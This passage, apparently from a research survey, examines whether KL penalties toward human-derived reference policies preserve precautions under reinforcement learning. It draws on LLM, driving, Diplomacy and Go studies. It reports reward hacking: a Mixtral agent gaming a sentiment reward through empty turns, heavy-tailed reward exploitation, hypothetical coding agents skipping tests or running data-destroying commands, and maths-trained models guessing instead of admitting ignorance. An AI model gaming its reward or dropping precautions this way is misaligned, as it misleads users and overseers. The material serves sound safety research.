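Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on the pretrained version of Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model. The agent played a teacher talking to a student, and wrote the teacher's lines by adjusting Mixtral's next-token probabilities. Unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

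The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token, as most developers did. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent that kept the agent from learning at all. They then designed the agent so that its total divergence over an episode could not exceed a budget. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10 nats, and discarded one of the four because it earned far less reward than the others.

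The agents learned to send empty turns. The student then tended to reply with an empty turn too, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. With a KL budget of 20 nats, an agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more turns and so more rewards into the 256 tokens. A budget of 10 nats was too small for an agent to change the spacing or keep every turn empty, but it used nearly all of that budget to move toward silence.

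Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns. After several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicts more of them, so staying silent adds almost no divergence. When the researchers doubled the episode length without changing the total KL budget, the 20-nat agents gave empty replies more often, and the 10-nat agents gave them about as often as before. The researchers advise developers to measure total divergence over an episode instead of per token.

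GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, compared pairs of transcripts. The margins of error were about five percentage points or less.

| Comparison | First agent judged better | First agent judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against unmodified Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against unmodified Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

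A single automated judge is generally weak evidence of quality, but here it only had to detect that a teacher had stopped talking. It is harder to tell whether the human data ruled out such silence. Cohen and colleagues reason that 10 nats corresponds to one conversation in about 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had just said "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from the human data while staying within 10 nats of Mixtral. But this is a guess about the data, and Mixtral could have learned the pattern directly from web text, which also contains templates and damaged transcripts with blank turns.

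Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment also did not test one premise of their theory, which is that policies close to the maximum reward have short descriptions and are therefore the kind of behaviour that a good imitator is slow to rule out. Silence was simple and probably the best available strategy, but its simplicity did not result from its being the best. They also concede that the theory concerns an unrealistic algorithm, and that both Mixtral and their training were too weak to confirm it directly. The experiment does support the claim that an optimizer can push an imitator into a simple pattern for a small KL penalty, after which the imitator continues the pattern.

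People nearly always reply when someone speaks to them, so by the calculation for a single choice, replying should be one of the best-protected habits. It disappeared because the reference predicts each action from the transcript so far, and the agent had written half of that transcript. A coding agent could lose a precaution in the same way. If it skips the tests for the first few files, the reference predicts skipping with higher probability, and the penalty for each later omission is smaller.

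### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference, which they call a pessimistic Bayesian imitator. It keeps a set of the most plausible models of the trusted person. A model belongs to the set if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all other models at least as plausible. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it.

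Suppose three models of an engineer remain in the set, and they assign probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 to her copying a database before altering it. The pessimistic imitator uses the lowest probability for each action, so it makes the copy with probability 0.60 and omits it with probability 0.05. The remaining 0.35 is the probability that it asks a person for help.

If the set contains the correct model of the engineer, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than she does. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from her, so a policy that stays within a KL budget for the imitator also stays within it for her. An action that she would never take has probability zero under both, so a policy with a finite budget can't take it. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the set always contains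 the correct model, provided that α is less than δ times that model's starting weight. They summarise the agent's rule as doing nothing that the person *might* never do, whereas the usual imitator excludes only what she would certainly never do.

The guarantee has several limitations. The models may disagree so much that no policy lies close to the imitator, and the agent must then be able to decline to act. A small α makes the guarantee more certain, but it also keeps more models in the set and produces more requests for help. An earlier theorem shows that the sum over all time of the cubed probability of asking is finite, which limits these requests in the long run. Nobody can compute the imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues knew of no practical approximation they would trust where a mistake could be catastrophic, so they could not test it. They also expect any strict tie to human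 behaviour to limit how far an agent can surpass people.

The guarantee that an agent will take a precaution is only as strong as the person's own consistency in taking it. If the engineer omits the copy one time in ten, an agent can omit it on a given occasion for a penalty of 2.3 nats relative to her behaviour. With the pessimistic imitator as the reference, the agent can still omit it, for a somewhat larger penalty. The guarantee is absolute only for omissions that she would never make.

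A reference policy can also rule out too many actions. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested this with a reference whose average action reached 60% of the best possible performance, and varied how widely its actions spread around that average. As the spread shrank toward zero, the KL penalty and the training updates exploded, and the agent's returns collapsed. An agent tied to such a reference could not learn a sensible precaution that its demonstrators did not take.

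### When rare outputs carry extreme rewards

A KL budget limits changes in probability, but a small change in probability can have a very large effect on an average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this effect in reward models. It treats the reward as the sum of an output's true value and an error, and examines the case where the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential decay.

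Suppose the error in the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t². Errors above a million then occur in one output in a trillion. A model that produces them in one output in 100,000 gains at least 10 points of average reward, while its KL divergence from the reference model stays below 0.0002 nats. Using rarer, larger errors achieves the same gain with even less divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, some policy earns an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small divergence. Nearly all its outputs are unchanged, so its true value can be no better than the reference's. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

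With light-tailed errors that are independent of true value, the result reverses. If true value has no upper limit, it grows without bound at the optimum as β approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues say that real errors probably violate the independence assumption. They also stress that the pathological policies are only one of many high-scoring families, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They think the failure is more likely when developers cap the divergence at a fixed value. Once rare extreme outputs supply most of the reward, making them more extreme raises the reward more than keeping ordinary answers good.

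Their measurements on two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized, were fairly reassuring. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result when the medium-sized model scored random strings of tokens. They also searched for token sequences that this model would score too highly. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have increased the KL divergence by about 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. The failure cannot occur with bounded rewards, so the 0-or-1 score of RLVR rules it out.

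However, a bounded reward does not bound unmeasured harm. The theorem applies to the average of any heavy-tailed quantity, including a loss that the reward ignores. Suppose one in 10,000 of the reference's outputs runs a command that destroys data worth 1,000 points. A model that runs the command in one output in 1,000 raises the average loss from 0.1 points to 1 point, but its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.0014 nats. Training will move in this direction only if the command also tends to raise the score, but in that case the KL penalty would do little to prevent it. Kwa and colleagues prove that a cap on the divergence does limit the change in an average when the quantity is light-tailed, but that assumption is least safe for the disastrous losses that precautions are meant to prevent.

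### Small changes that add up over many steps

Small changes can also add up to a large drift when an agent acts over many steps. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) illustrates this with a program that chooses insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the patient's health, while the training reward prioritises reducing the cost of insulin. A program that gives slightly less insulin each time chooses doses close to those of the reference policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

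They therefore recommend penalising differences in the *occupancy measure*, the share of time that a policy spends in each state, or taking each action in each state. They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence, the quantity that bounded the change in a habit's share in the previous section. It grows exponentially with the logarithm of the probability ratio, where KL grows linearly, so it charges much more for outputs that the reference almost never produces. Their main theorem is

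(gain in true value)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [ (gain in score)/σ_score − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ].

Under the reference, true value and score have standard deviations σ_true and σ_score and correlation r, and χ² compares the two occupancy measures. The theorem requires that r be positive and that the trained policy visit only states and actions that the reference sometimes visits. If the right-hand side is above zero, the trained policy has improved on the reference in true value as well as in score. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give such a guarantee in general.

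They compared the penalties in several simulated tasks. The glucose and traffic scores are in thousands, and higher is better throughout.

| True reward | Glucose control | Pandemic policy | Traffic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | −2.28 |
| Trained with no penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 | −57.38 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | −12.20 | −1.33 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −47.6 | −11.17 | −1.15 |
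| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 | −2.65 | −0.93 |

The penalties on actions and on occupancy both prevented disaster, but for glucose and the pandemic the penalty on actions did little or no better than the reference policy. The figures overstate how well every method would do in practice, because each is the median of five runs at the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a developer would not normally be able to measure true reward. The two penalties are the same for a chatbot's single reply, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

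In the shared-server example, their theorem would preserve the database copy if the developer knew the true values. Under the reference, one job in 10,000 ends in the 1,000-point loss. That loss accounts for most of the variation in true value, so the correlation between score and true value across finished jobs is only about 0.04. The theorem then gives a penalty of 0.45 times the square root of χ². Because this penalty grows linearly from the reference, any coefficient above 0.03 would make the penalty for the first omission larger than its gain, which would keep the copy at its full 90%.

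A developer would have to estimate the correlation from data, though, and about 60% of samples of 5,000 jobs from the reference contain no loss. In those samples the score and the true value are identical, so the estimated correlation is 1 and the recommended penalty is zero. A penalty on states can also miss the disappearance of a precaution. It can catch this when the consequences build up visibly, as with glucose, but not when they appear after the episode ends.

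### Collapse onto a few behaviours

Researchers also disagree about why KL-penalised training makes models less varied. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) argue that such training implicitly minimises a reverse divergence to a target distribution, which lets the model concentrate on some high-probability parts of the target and neglect others. They propose a family of divergences that runs from reverse to forward, where moving toward the forward end preserves more variety but loses some precision. *Beyond Mode Collapse* also attributes the loss of variety to the reverse direction.

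GX-Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) argue that the problem lies in the target itself. A model flexible enough to match the target exactly will do so under either direction of the KL divergence, so its outputs will be only as varied as the target. They calculate from the reweighting formula that if two outputs are equally likely under the reference and one scores 0.1 higher, that output becomes about 10^43 times more likely than the other at β = 0.001. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly traces the pressure to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty opposes but does not remove.

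The disagreement is partly about whether real training gets near its optimum. Near the optimum, the direction in which the model approaches the target hardly matters, but Kruszewski and colleagues may be right that it affects which behaviours survive when training stops early or learns from a few samples per prompt.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves in a lemma that the best policy under a KL penalty gives some probability to every action the reference allows, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. This seems to contradict the collapse result, but both results are correct. A precaution with a probability of 10^−43 is still possible, though it would never appear in use.

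When rewards are equal, "collapse" has a milder meaning. GX-Chen and colleagues call a solution varied only if every high-reward output has a high probability. The optimum under RLVR keeps correct answers in their original proportions, so it is not varied by this definition if some of those answers were rare. A rare precaution would still appear in it at its old frequency.

A weak penalty can affect what a model is able to do when instructed, as well as what it does by default. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models toward one side of disagreements about cultural values. They found that models trained with a weaker penalty for departing from the starting model were less able to take the other side when told to. If precautions behave like values in this respect, a user might not be able to restore a lost precaution by asking for it.

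GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, changes the reward. It counts outputs that score above a threshold as good, and gives those that the reference model rarely produces just enough extra reward to make all good outputs equally likely at the optimum. This would make a rare precaution as likely as the common way of working, provided the output still scored above the threshold, but it would do the same for a rare shortcut that passed the check.

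## Experiments in games and driving with and without human data

Driving and game-playing programs can learn from a reward alone, so researchers can train the same program with and without human data to see what that data contributes. They can't run this comparison on language models, which learn language from human text.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for driving in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They took road layouts, starting positions and destinations from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a set of nine-second traffic recordings by the self-driving car company Waymo. Their simulator put up to 32 cars, cyclists and pedestrians in each scene, each controlled by a copy of the same small neural network. An agent gained one point for reaching its destination and lost one for a collision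 or for leaving the road. The reward did not cover lanes, following distances or giving way, so an agent could in principle get the maximum reward while driving backwards or on the wrong side of the road.

The network started with random weights and practised for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving. One version learned from the reward alone. The other also had a KL penalty toward an anchor, a separate network that predicted what a Waymo car would do next while an expert human drove it. The researchers trained four anchors, on 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of this driving, and froze each one before self-play began. They used the forward KL divergence, with the anchor as the first argument, and set β to 0.075 throughout.

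They then tested each program on 10,000 new scenes. The program drove one car, while every other road user repeated its recorded movements. A collision counted as the program's fault if the other vehicle was in front of the program's car and the car was moving toward it.

| Human data behind the anchor | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Arrived without incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
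| None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Adding thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions to a third of the rate without human data, and more data made no clear further difference. With only ten minutes, at-fault collisions fell, but total collisions rose and fewer cars arrived without incident than with no human data.

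Every anchored version of the program left the road about twice as often as the version without human data. The human recordings may be partly responsible. When Cornelisse and colleagues replayed the human drivers' routes in the simulator, 0.8% counted as leaving the road. This rose to 1.2%, about the same rate as the anchored programs, when the movements were rounded to the fixed set of actions available to the agents.

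The program arrived without incident almost exactly as often with the 30-minute anchor as without one. With the anchor, it caused fewer collisions, but it left the road more often and was in more collisions that counted as someone else's fault (1.3% of scenes, against 0.6% without the anchor). The recorded cars cannot brake, so some of them probably hit the program's car because it had begun to drive more patiently.

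That patience is the clearest sign of inherited habits. Anchored cars took 64 steps of 0.1 seconds each to finish a scene, and unanchored cars took 38. In videos, the anchored cars kept longer following distances, avoided cutting in and gave way at junctions. The reward did not include speed, but the training algorithm discounted later points by 1% per step, as most such algorithms do. Arriving after 38 steps was worth 0.68 points, and arriving after 64 steps was worth 0.53. Self-play without an anchor removed the human pace because driving slowly lowered the discounted score, as the reweighting formula predicts for any habit that reduces reward.

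Slower driving also made the remaining collisions less dangerous. Without human data, 23.3% of at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially. With the anchor, 2.0% did. The 30-minute anchor was trained on only 200 nine-second clips, which are unlikely to have contained many emergencies. The program probably avoided severe crashes by generally driving slowly and leaving space, rather than by learning from people how to handle emergencies.

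On its own, the anchor trained on 30 minutes of data finished only 37% of the test scenes without incident. Self-play corrected its mistakes because the reward penalised them directly. Where several ways of driving earned about the same reward, the penalty for deviating from the anchor favoured the one that people used. Imitation alone needed far more data to produce safe driving. SMART, a strong imitation model, caused collisions in 12.5% of scenes when trained on 30 minutes of data and in 1.6% when trained on 52 days.

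The threefold improvement warrants some caution because replayed traffic never reacts, so the test favours a driver who fits into what the humans happened to do. Cornelisse and colleagues also ran the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, using two kinds of traffic, neither with people driving live. Against recordings, at-fault collisions fell from 4.9% without an anchor to 2.6% with the 30-minute one. Against simple rule-following cars that slow down for the car ahead, they fell only from 3.8% to 2.8%, and the 3-hour anchor gave 3.6%, which is within the margin of error of the result without an anchor.

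The version without human data still used some, since its starting positions and destinations came from human drivers. The number of different scenes mattered more than the anchor. With the 30-minute anchor, the at-fault rate was 14% when the program practised on 10 scenes and 0.7% when it practised on 50,000. The agents could observe the lanes, lines and edges of the road but not traffic lights, so the experiment did not test whether an anchor would teach a program to stop at a red light.

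Earlier attempts to anchor self-play were smaller. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, a 2024 version was limited to 140 million steps because its simulator was slow. *SPACeR* (2025) used a large imitation model as its anchor and reported driving competitive with the best imitation learning. That anchor was trained on the full Waymo dataset, and the pedestrians and cyclists in training followed human recordings, so it is hard to tell how much of the result came from the penalty.

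### Writing the conventions into the reward

Developers can also get humanlike driving by rewarding it. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving program at Apple on 1.6 billion kilometres of self-play in the GIGAFLOW simulator, without recordings of human driving. The program beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks. The team also observed it zipper merging where lanes closed and taking turns at junctions without signals.

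They call the reward minimalistic, but Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned terms in it. Agents earned points for reaching their goals, avoiding collisions, staying centred in the lane and pointing along it. They lost points for running red lights or stop signs and accelerating harshly. Some of these terms encode human conventions that the designers had to know about and write down.

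The weights on the terms varied randomly across simulated drivers, and each driver could observe its own weights. Some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a rare few were willing to drive against traffic. After training, the researchers could make the program more willing to run red lights by lowering the weight it was given for that term. The program followed a convention to the extent that it was rewarded for doing so, as one would expect with a narrow reward, but here the designers had deliberately broadened the reward.

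Zipper merging is different, because the reward had no term for it. Drivers who must share a narrowing road and avoid collisions have good reason to take turns, and agents can learn this through self-play. They can't learn from self-play which side of the road people use, because both sides work equally well when every driver is a copy of the same program.

GIGAFLOW's best-known result is an average of more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. That figure comes from traffic consisting only of copies of the program, with their settings adjusted to put safety first, so it measures how well the copies drive with each other. The evidence about driving with people comes from the benchmarks. In one built from real recordings, where the other cars followed human routes but adjusted their speed, the program had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and its makers judged five to be avoidable and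 the program's fault. On a separate measure of resemblance to human driving, it scored 0.62. Cornelisse and colleagues report 0.680 for their unanchored program and 0.725 with 30 minutes of human data, though differences in set-up make the two studies hard to compare.

GIGAFLOW's approach may be difficult to repeat. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to do so, with the eventual aim of driving in Tartu, Estonia, but its models did not match GIGAFLOW's performance. A human anchor requires less design work and can pass on conventions that nobody thought to list, but it also passes on human faults.

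### Why seven players need conventions

The board game Diplomacy offers a cleaner test of conventions because researchers can vary the number of players. In the full game, seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe, and each tries to control 18 of its 34 supply centres. They all give their orders at the same time, and in the "no-press" version they cannot talk. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA to play both the seven-player no-press game and a popular two-player version, using only self-play and the rules.

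In the two-player version, DORA played 26 games against top human specialists. It won all 13 as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the much harder side. Its overall average was 78% after correcting for luck.

The seven-player results were very different. The researchers had one program play against six copies of another and measured the single program's average share of the score, which would be 14.3% if all seven players were equal. SearchBot was an earlier program that searched for good moves using networks trained on human games. The "human-start" program began from such networks and used the same kind of reinforcement learning as DORA.

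| Single program | Six opponents | Score of the single program |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| Human-start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Human-start | 0.5% |
| Human-start | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-start | 2.2% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |

DORA was below average among programs that played roughly as people do, but a lone SearchBot lost badly at a table of DORAs. DORA could not cooperate properly with a second DORA whose training was identical except for the random seed. The same method did more than three times as well among humanlike opponents when it started from human data.

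A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a fixed result against any opponent. If the game has several equilibria, two players using strategies from different ones do no worse than if they had used the same one. A program that finds any equilibrium is therefore guaranteed that result against people, even if it has never seen a person play.

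This fails when players must cooperate. Suppose two allies in Diplomacy want to take a province defended by one enemy unit. Either ally can attack while the other orders a unit to support the attack, and the support counts only if it matches the attack exactly. Both plans work, and each is an equilibrium, but if both allies attack, each expecting the other's support, both attacks fail. Self-play settles arbitrarily on one plan for each such situation. People have settled on their own conventions, which a program can learn only from people.

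The need to coordinate matters, and the number of players is only a rough guide to that need. Self-play without human data reached superhuman strength in six-player poker, where players have little reason to help each other. But even two drivers on a road need to coordinate which side they use. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) gives an extreme case, a cooperative game in which players can send each other free-form messages. Programs that learned such a game entirely by self-play would almost certainly not use English.

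### Keeping Diplomacy programs close to people

The human-start program kept some human conventions because the researchers limited what it could change. During its training games it chose among candidate moves from the original human-trained network, which they never updated, and they stopped training early. This combination gave the best results. Restricting the candidates works somewhat like a KL penalty, since a move that people would hardly ever consider rarely becomes a candidate.

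Even so, the program no longer played much like people. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested how often programs could predict the orders that people gave in real games. The human-start program's top choice matched 37.8% of them, and DORA's matched 29.1%. Jacob and colleagues judged both results poor. A program can therefore do well among humanlike opponents without closely resembling people, and this one needed only part of the human repertoire to do so.

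Jacob and colleagues applied the penalty while the program was choosing a move rather than during training. Their method, piKL, samples up to 30 likely moves for each player from a network that imitates people. A second network, also trained on human games, estimates how good the resulting positions would be. The program then simulates the turn many times. In each round, every player picks a move and adjusts to what the others picked, with a KL penalty for departing from the imitation network. After many rounds, a player's probabilities approach those of the reweighting formula, with the imitation network as the reference policy and the average value of each move, which depends on what the other players do, as the reward. Jacob and colleagues prove that when every player follows the method, the result approaches an equilibrium in which each player is doing the best they can, given the penalty,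 and that the divergence from the imitation network ends up no larger than a constant divided by β.

Their results varied with the strength of the penalty. At β = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation network, and against six copies of that network it scored 1.4 times as much as the network itself. At β = 0.001, against the same opponents, it scored about 5% more than the same search without a penalty and predicted human orders about 6% more accurately. In games with seven players drawn at random from a pool of eight programs, the average score was 32.9% for piKL at β = 0.001, 31.3% for the unpenalised search and 7.9% for the imitation network alone. Most of the strength came from search, and the penalty added little.

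A similar pattern appeared in chess and Go. A standard search method for these games already behaves approximately as if it had a forward KL penalty toward its starting network. With networks trained on human games and a moderate penalty, the search predicted human moves slightly better than the network alone, and many settings also played much better. In Go, search raised the share of professional moves predicted correctly from 57.8% to 58.5%, but with too weak a penalty the share fell below 57.8%. Strong human players also look ahead, so a little search makes a program play more like them, but a lot takes it beyond human play.

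The 2022 Diplomacy work combined piKL with self-play training in a program called Diplodocus. Two versions with different training settings played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Both versions had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games, and a rating system placed them first and third. This is stronger evidence of compatibility with people than recorded traffic can give, because the human players could react to the program, trust or betray it, and learn its habits between games.

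DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached expert human level at the war game StarCraft II in 2019, had already used the penalty for another purpose. It began as an imitation of human players and improved by self-play, with a KL penalty for departing from that imitation. StarCraft matches between two players do not require shared conventions. The developers, as quoted by Jacob and colleagues, used the penalty "to aid in exploration and to preserve strategic diversity". Human games contain many ways of playing, including some that a program starting at random might take a very long time to find.

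### Go without human games

Go is the strongest case for discarding human data. The version of DeepMind's AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had first learned to predict the moves of human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and learned only by playing itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report that after three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the earlier version by 100 games to none.

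AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and training method, so that score does not isolate the effect of the human data. In a closer comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professional moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network overtook it in playing strength within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that people had developed over centuries and later replaced some of them with its own variations.

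This did no harm in Go, because the aim of the game is to win and the reward measures exactly that. A human opening that lowers the chance of winning has no other benefit that the reward leaves out. The two players have opposite interests, so the program does not need to share conventions with anyone.

Yet the same kind of training left a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, a leading open-source Go program that learns by self-play. They trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Human amateurs could beat this opponent, but it won by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones around one of the opponent's groups, then surrounding the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. People can see the danger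 and can also learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions from such attacks. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defence and two others. The other two were repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with other versions of the ring.

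The two-player guarantee applies to a program that has reached an exact equilibrium, and self-play only approaches one. During self-play, a program meets few positions that a sensible copy of itself would never create, so it has little practice at them. The same gap appeared in two-player Diplomacy. Bakhtin and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to exploit DORA, the program that had beaten top human players, and that opponent won about 90% of its games.

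Neither Go study tested whether training on human games would have closed the gap. Human experts rarely build such rings against each other, so records of their games would contain few examples. People probably avoid this weakness because they habitually count to see whether a group can be captured, wherever it is and whatever its shape. A network would learn that habit by imitating human moves only if the recorded moves depended on it often enough.

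### Clear rewards and little to lose

In all these experiments, researchers could measure what they cared about, such as wins in a game or collisions in a simulator. When a program lacked a convention, its score dropped as soon as it met partners who relied on one. A language model's reward often doesn't reflect such a gap so directly. If a model stops copying a database before altering it, the loss may come months later, in a setting where nobody is measuring the model's performance. These experiments are therefore better evidence about conventions than about precautions, whose value seldom shows in a short game or a nine-second traffic scene. Following distances in the driving study are an exception, because leaving them out caused crashes within seconds.

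Most of the programs also started from scratch. The driving program had no human habits when self-play began, so its penalty gave it habits rather than preserving existing ones. A language model starts close to its reference policy and moves away from it under the reward. In theory, the best policy for a given reward and penalty is the same from either starting point, but training that stops early may produce different policies. The amount of human data needed does not carry over either. Half an hour of driving data covers most of what a nine-second scene requires, but human text contains far more habits, many of them rare.

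Two Diplomacy programs were trained in the same order as language models, first by imitation and then on reward, without a KL penalty. One, the human-start program, became strong while drifting away from human play. For the other, older program, Jacob and colleagues report that Paquette and colleagues trained a network in 2019 that imitated human players reasonably well, but that cooperation between the players broke down after further training with reinforcement learning. In the later pool of eight programs, the reinforced version averaged 4.7% and the imitation-only version 3.7%, a slight improvement by the measure used in training.

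## Tests before and after reinforcement learning: admitting ignorance and refusing harm

Researchers have to test language models for a habit directly, before and after reinforcement learning, because the models play no tournaments that would show when the habit has gone. Three results from 2025 seem to disagree. In one, models trained on maths problems almost stopped admitting that they could not answer a question. In another, after similar training, models gave harmful answers about as rarely as before. In the third, models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in situations unrelated to code. Most of the difference comes from what each reward favoured and whether the habit ever came up in the answers it scored.

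### Maths training and "I don't know"

Saying "I don't know" is a precaution, because it gives up a chance of being right to avoid misleading others. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how RLVR affects this habit. They used two pretrained models, Qwen2.5-7B and the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and two instruction-tuned ones, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained each model for 200 steps on about 40,000 competition maths problems with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

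The researchers then gave the models three sets of questions that have no answer. One contained 600 maths word problems that people had labelled unanswerable. Another contained 246 competition problems from which an OpenAI model had removed something essential or made it vague, for example by asking for the average of some integers without saying which. The third contained 1,032 factual questions, such as where all aliens are located.

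The models seldom admitted ignorance even before training, with average rates between 0 and 20%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so on 30% of the word problems, and training cut this to 8%. Nine of the twelve rates (four models on three sets) ended at 2% or lower. Both kinds of model lost the habit, though the pretrained models had learned only from human text and any machine-written text mixed in with it, while the instruction-tuned models had also learned from example answers. Because the rates started low and the prompt told the models what to do, ordinary maths training removed a weak habit and some willingness to follow an instruction.

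The reward explains why. It gave 1 point for the correct answer and 0 for anything else, and every training problem had a correct answer. "I don't know" therefore always earned 0, the same as a wrong answer, while an attempt could earn 1. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem, an attempt earns 0.02 points more on average than "I don't know". The KL penalty in these runs had a β of 0.001, so by the reweighting formula, this advantage multiplies the odds of attempting the problem by at least exp(20), or about 485 million.

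That calculation applies to the training problems, all of which could be solved. But the models also stopped admitting ignorance about unsolvable questions, which never appeared in training. This is probably because the model uses the same parameters for both kinds of question, and training rewarded it for working towards a number but never for saying that something was missing. *The Reasoning Trap*, by Yin, Sha and colleagues, reports a similar effect in models that call external tools. The more reinforcement learning strengthened a model's reasoning, the more the model hallucinated tools when the right one was not available.

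### Paying for the admission

Shi and colleagues restored the habit of admitting ignorance by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarding only "I don't know" on those. The table shows the results after ordinary training and after this mixed training.

| Model | "I don't know" on unanswerable word problems | "I don't know" on unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on solvable grade-school problems |
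|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (pretrained) | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (pretrained) | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |

The small maths model's behaviour barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training. For the other three models, 10% was enough, and the two instruction-tuned models often levelled off within 50 steps. Accuracy fell by a few points on most tests, but the four models lost between 3 and 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

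Some of that loss may come from faulty data. Two of the researchers checked 300 altered problems and judged 87% of them to be unanswerable. Rewarding "I don't know" on a problem that still has an answer teaches the model to decline questions it should try to answer.

The jump on factual questions is the most surprising result, because every unanswerable question in training was about maths. Shi and colleagues take it as evidence that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge. Their test cannot establish that, because it contained only unanswerable factual questions, and a model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%. The maths results are better evidence of judgement, since the models still solved most of the solvable problems.

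Developers can also discourage guessing by penalizing wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − λ(1 − p), which is positive only if λ is below p/(1 − p). This is known as Chow's rule, after a 1970 result on when a classifier should decline to answer. The reward in the maths runs corresponds to λ = 0, so guessing has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance whenever p is above zero.

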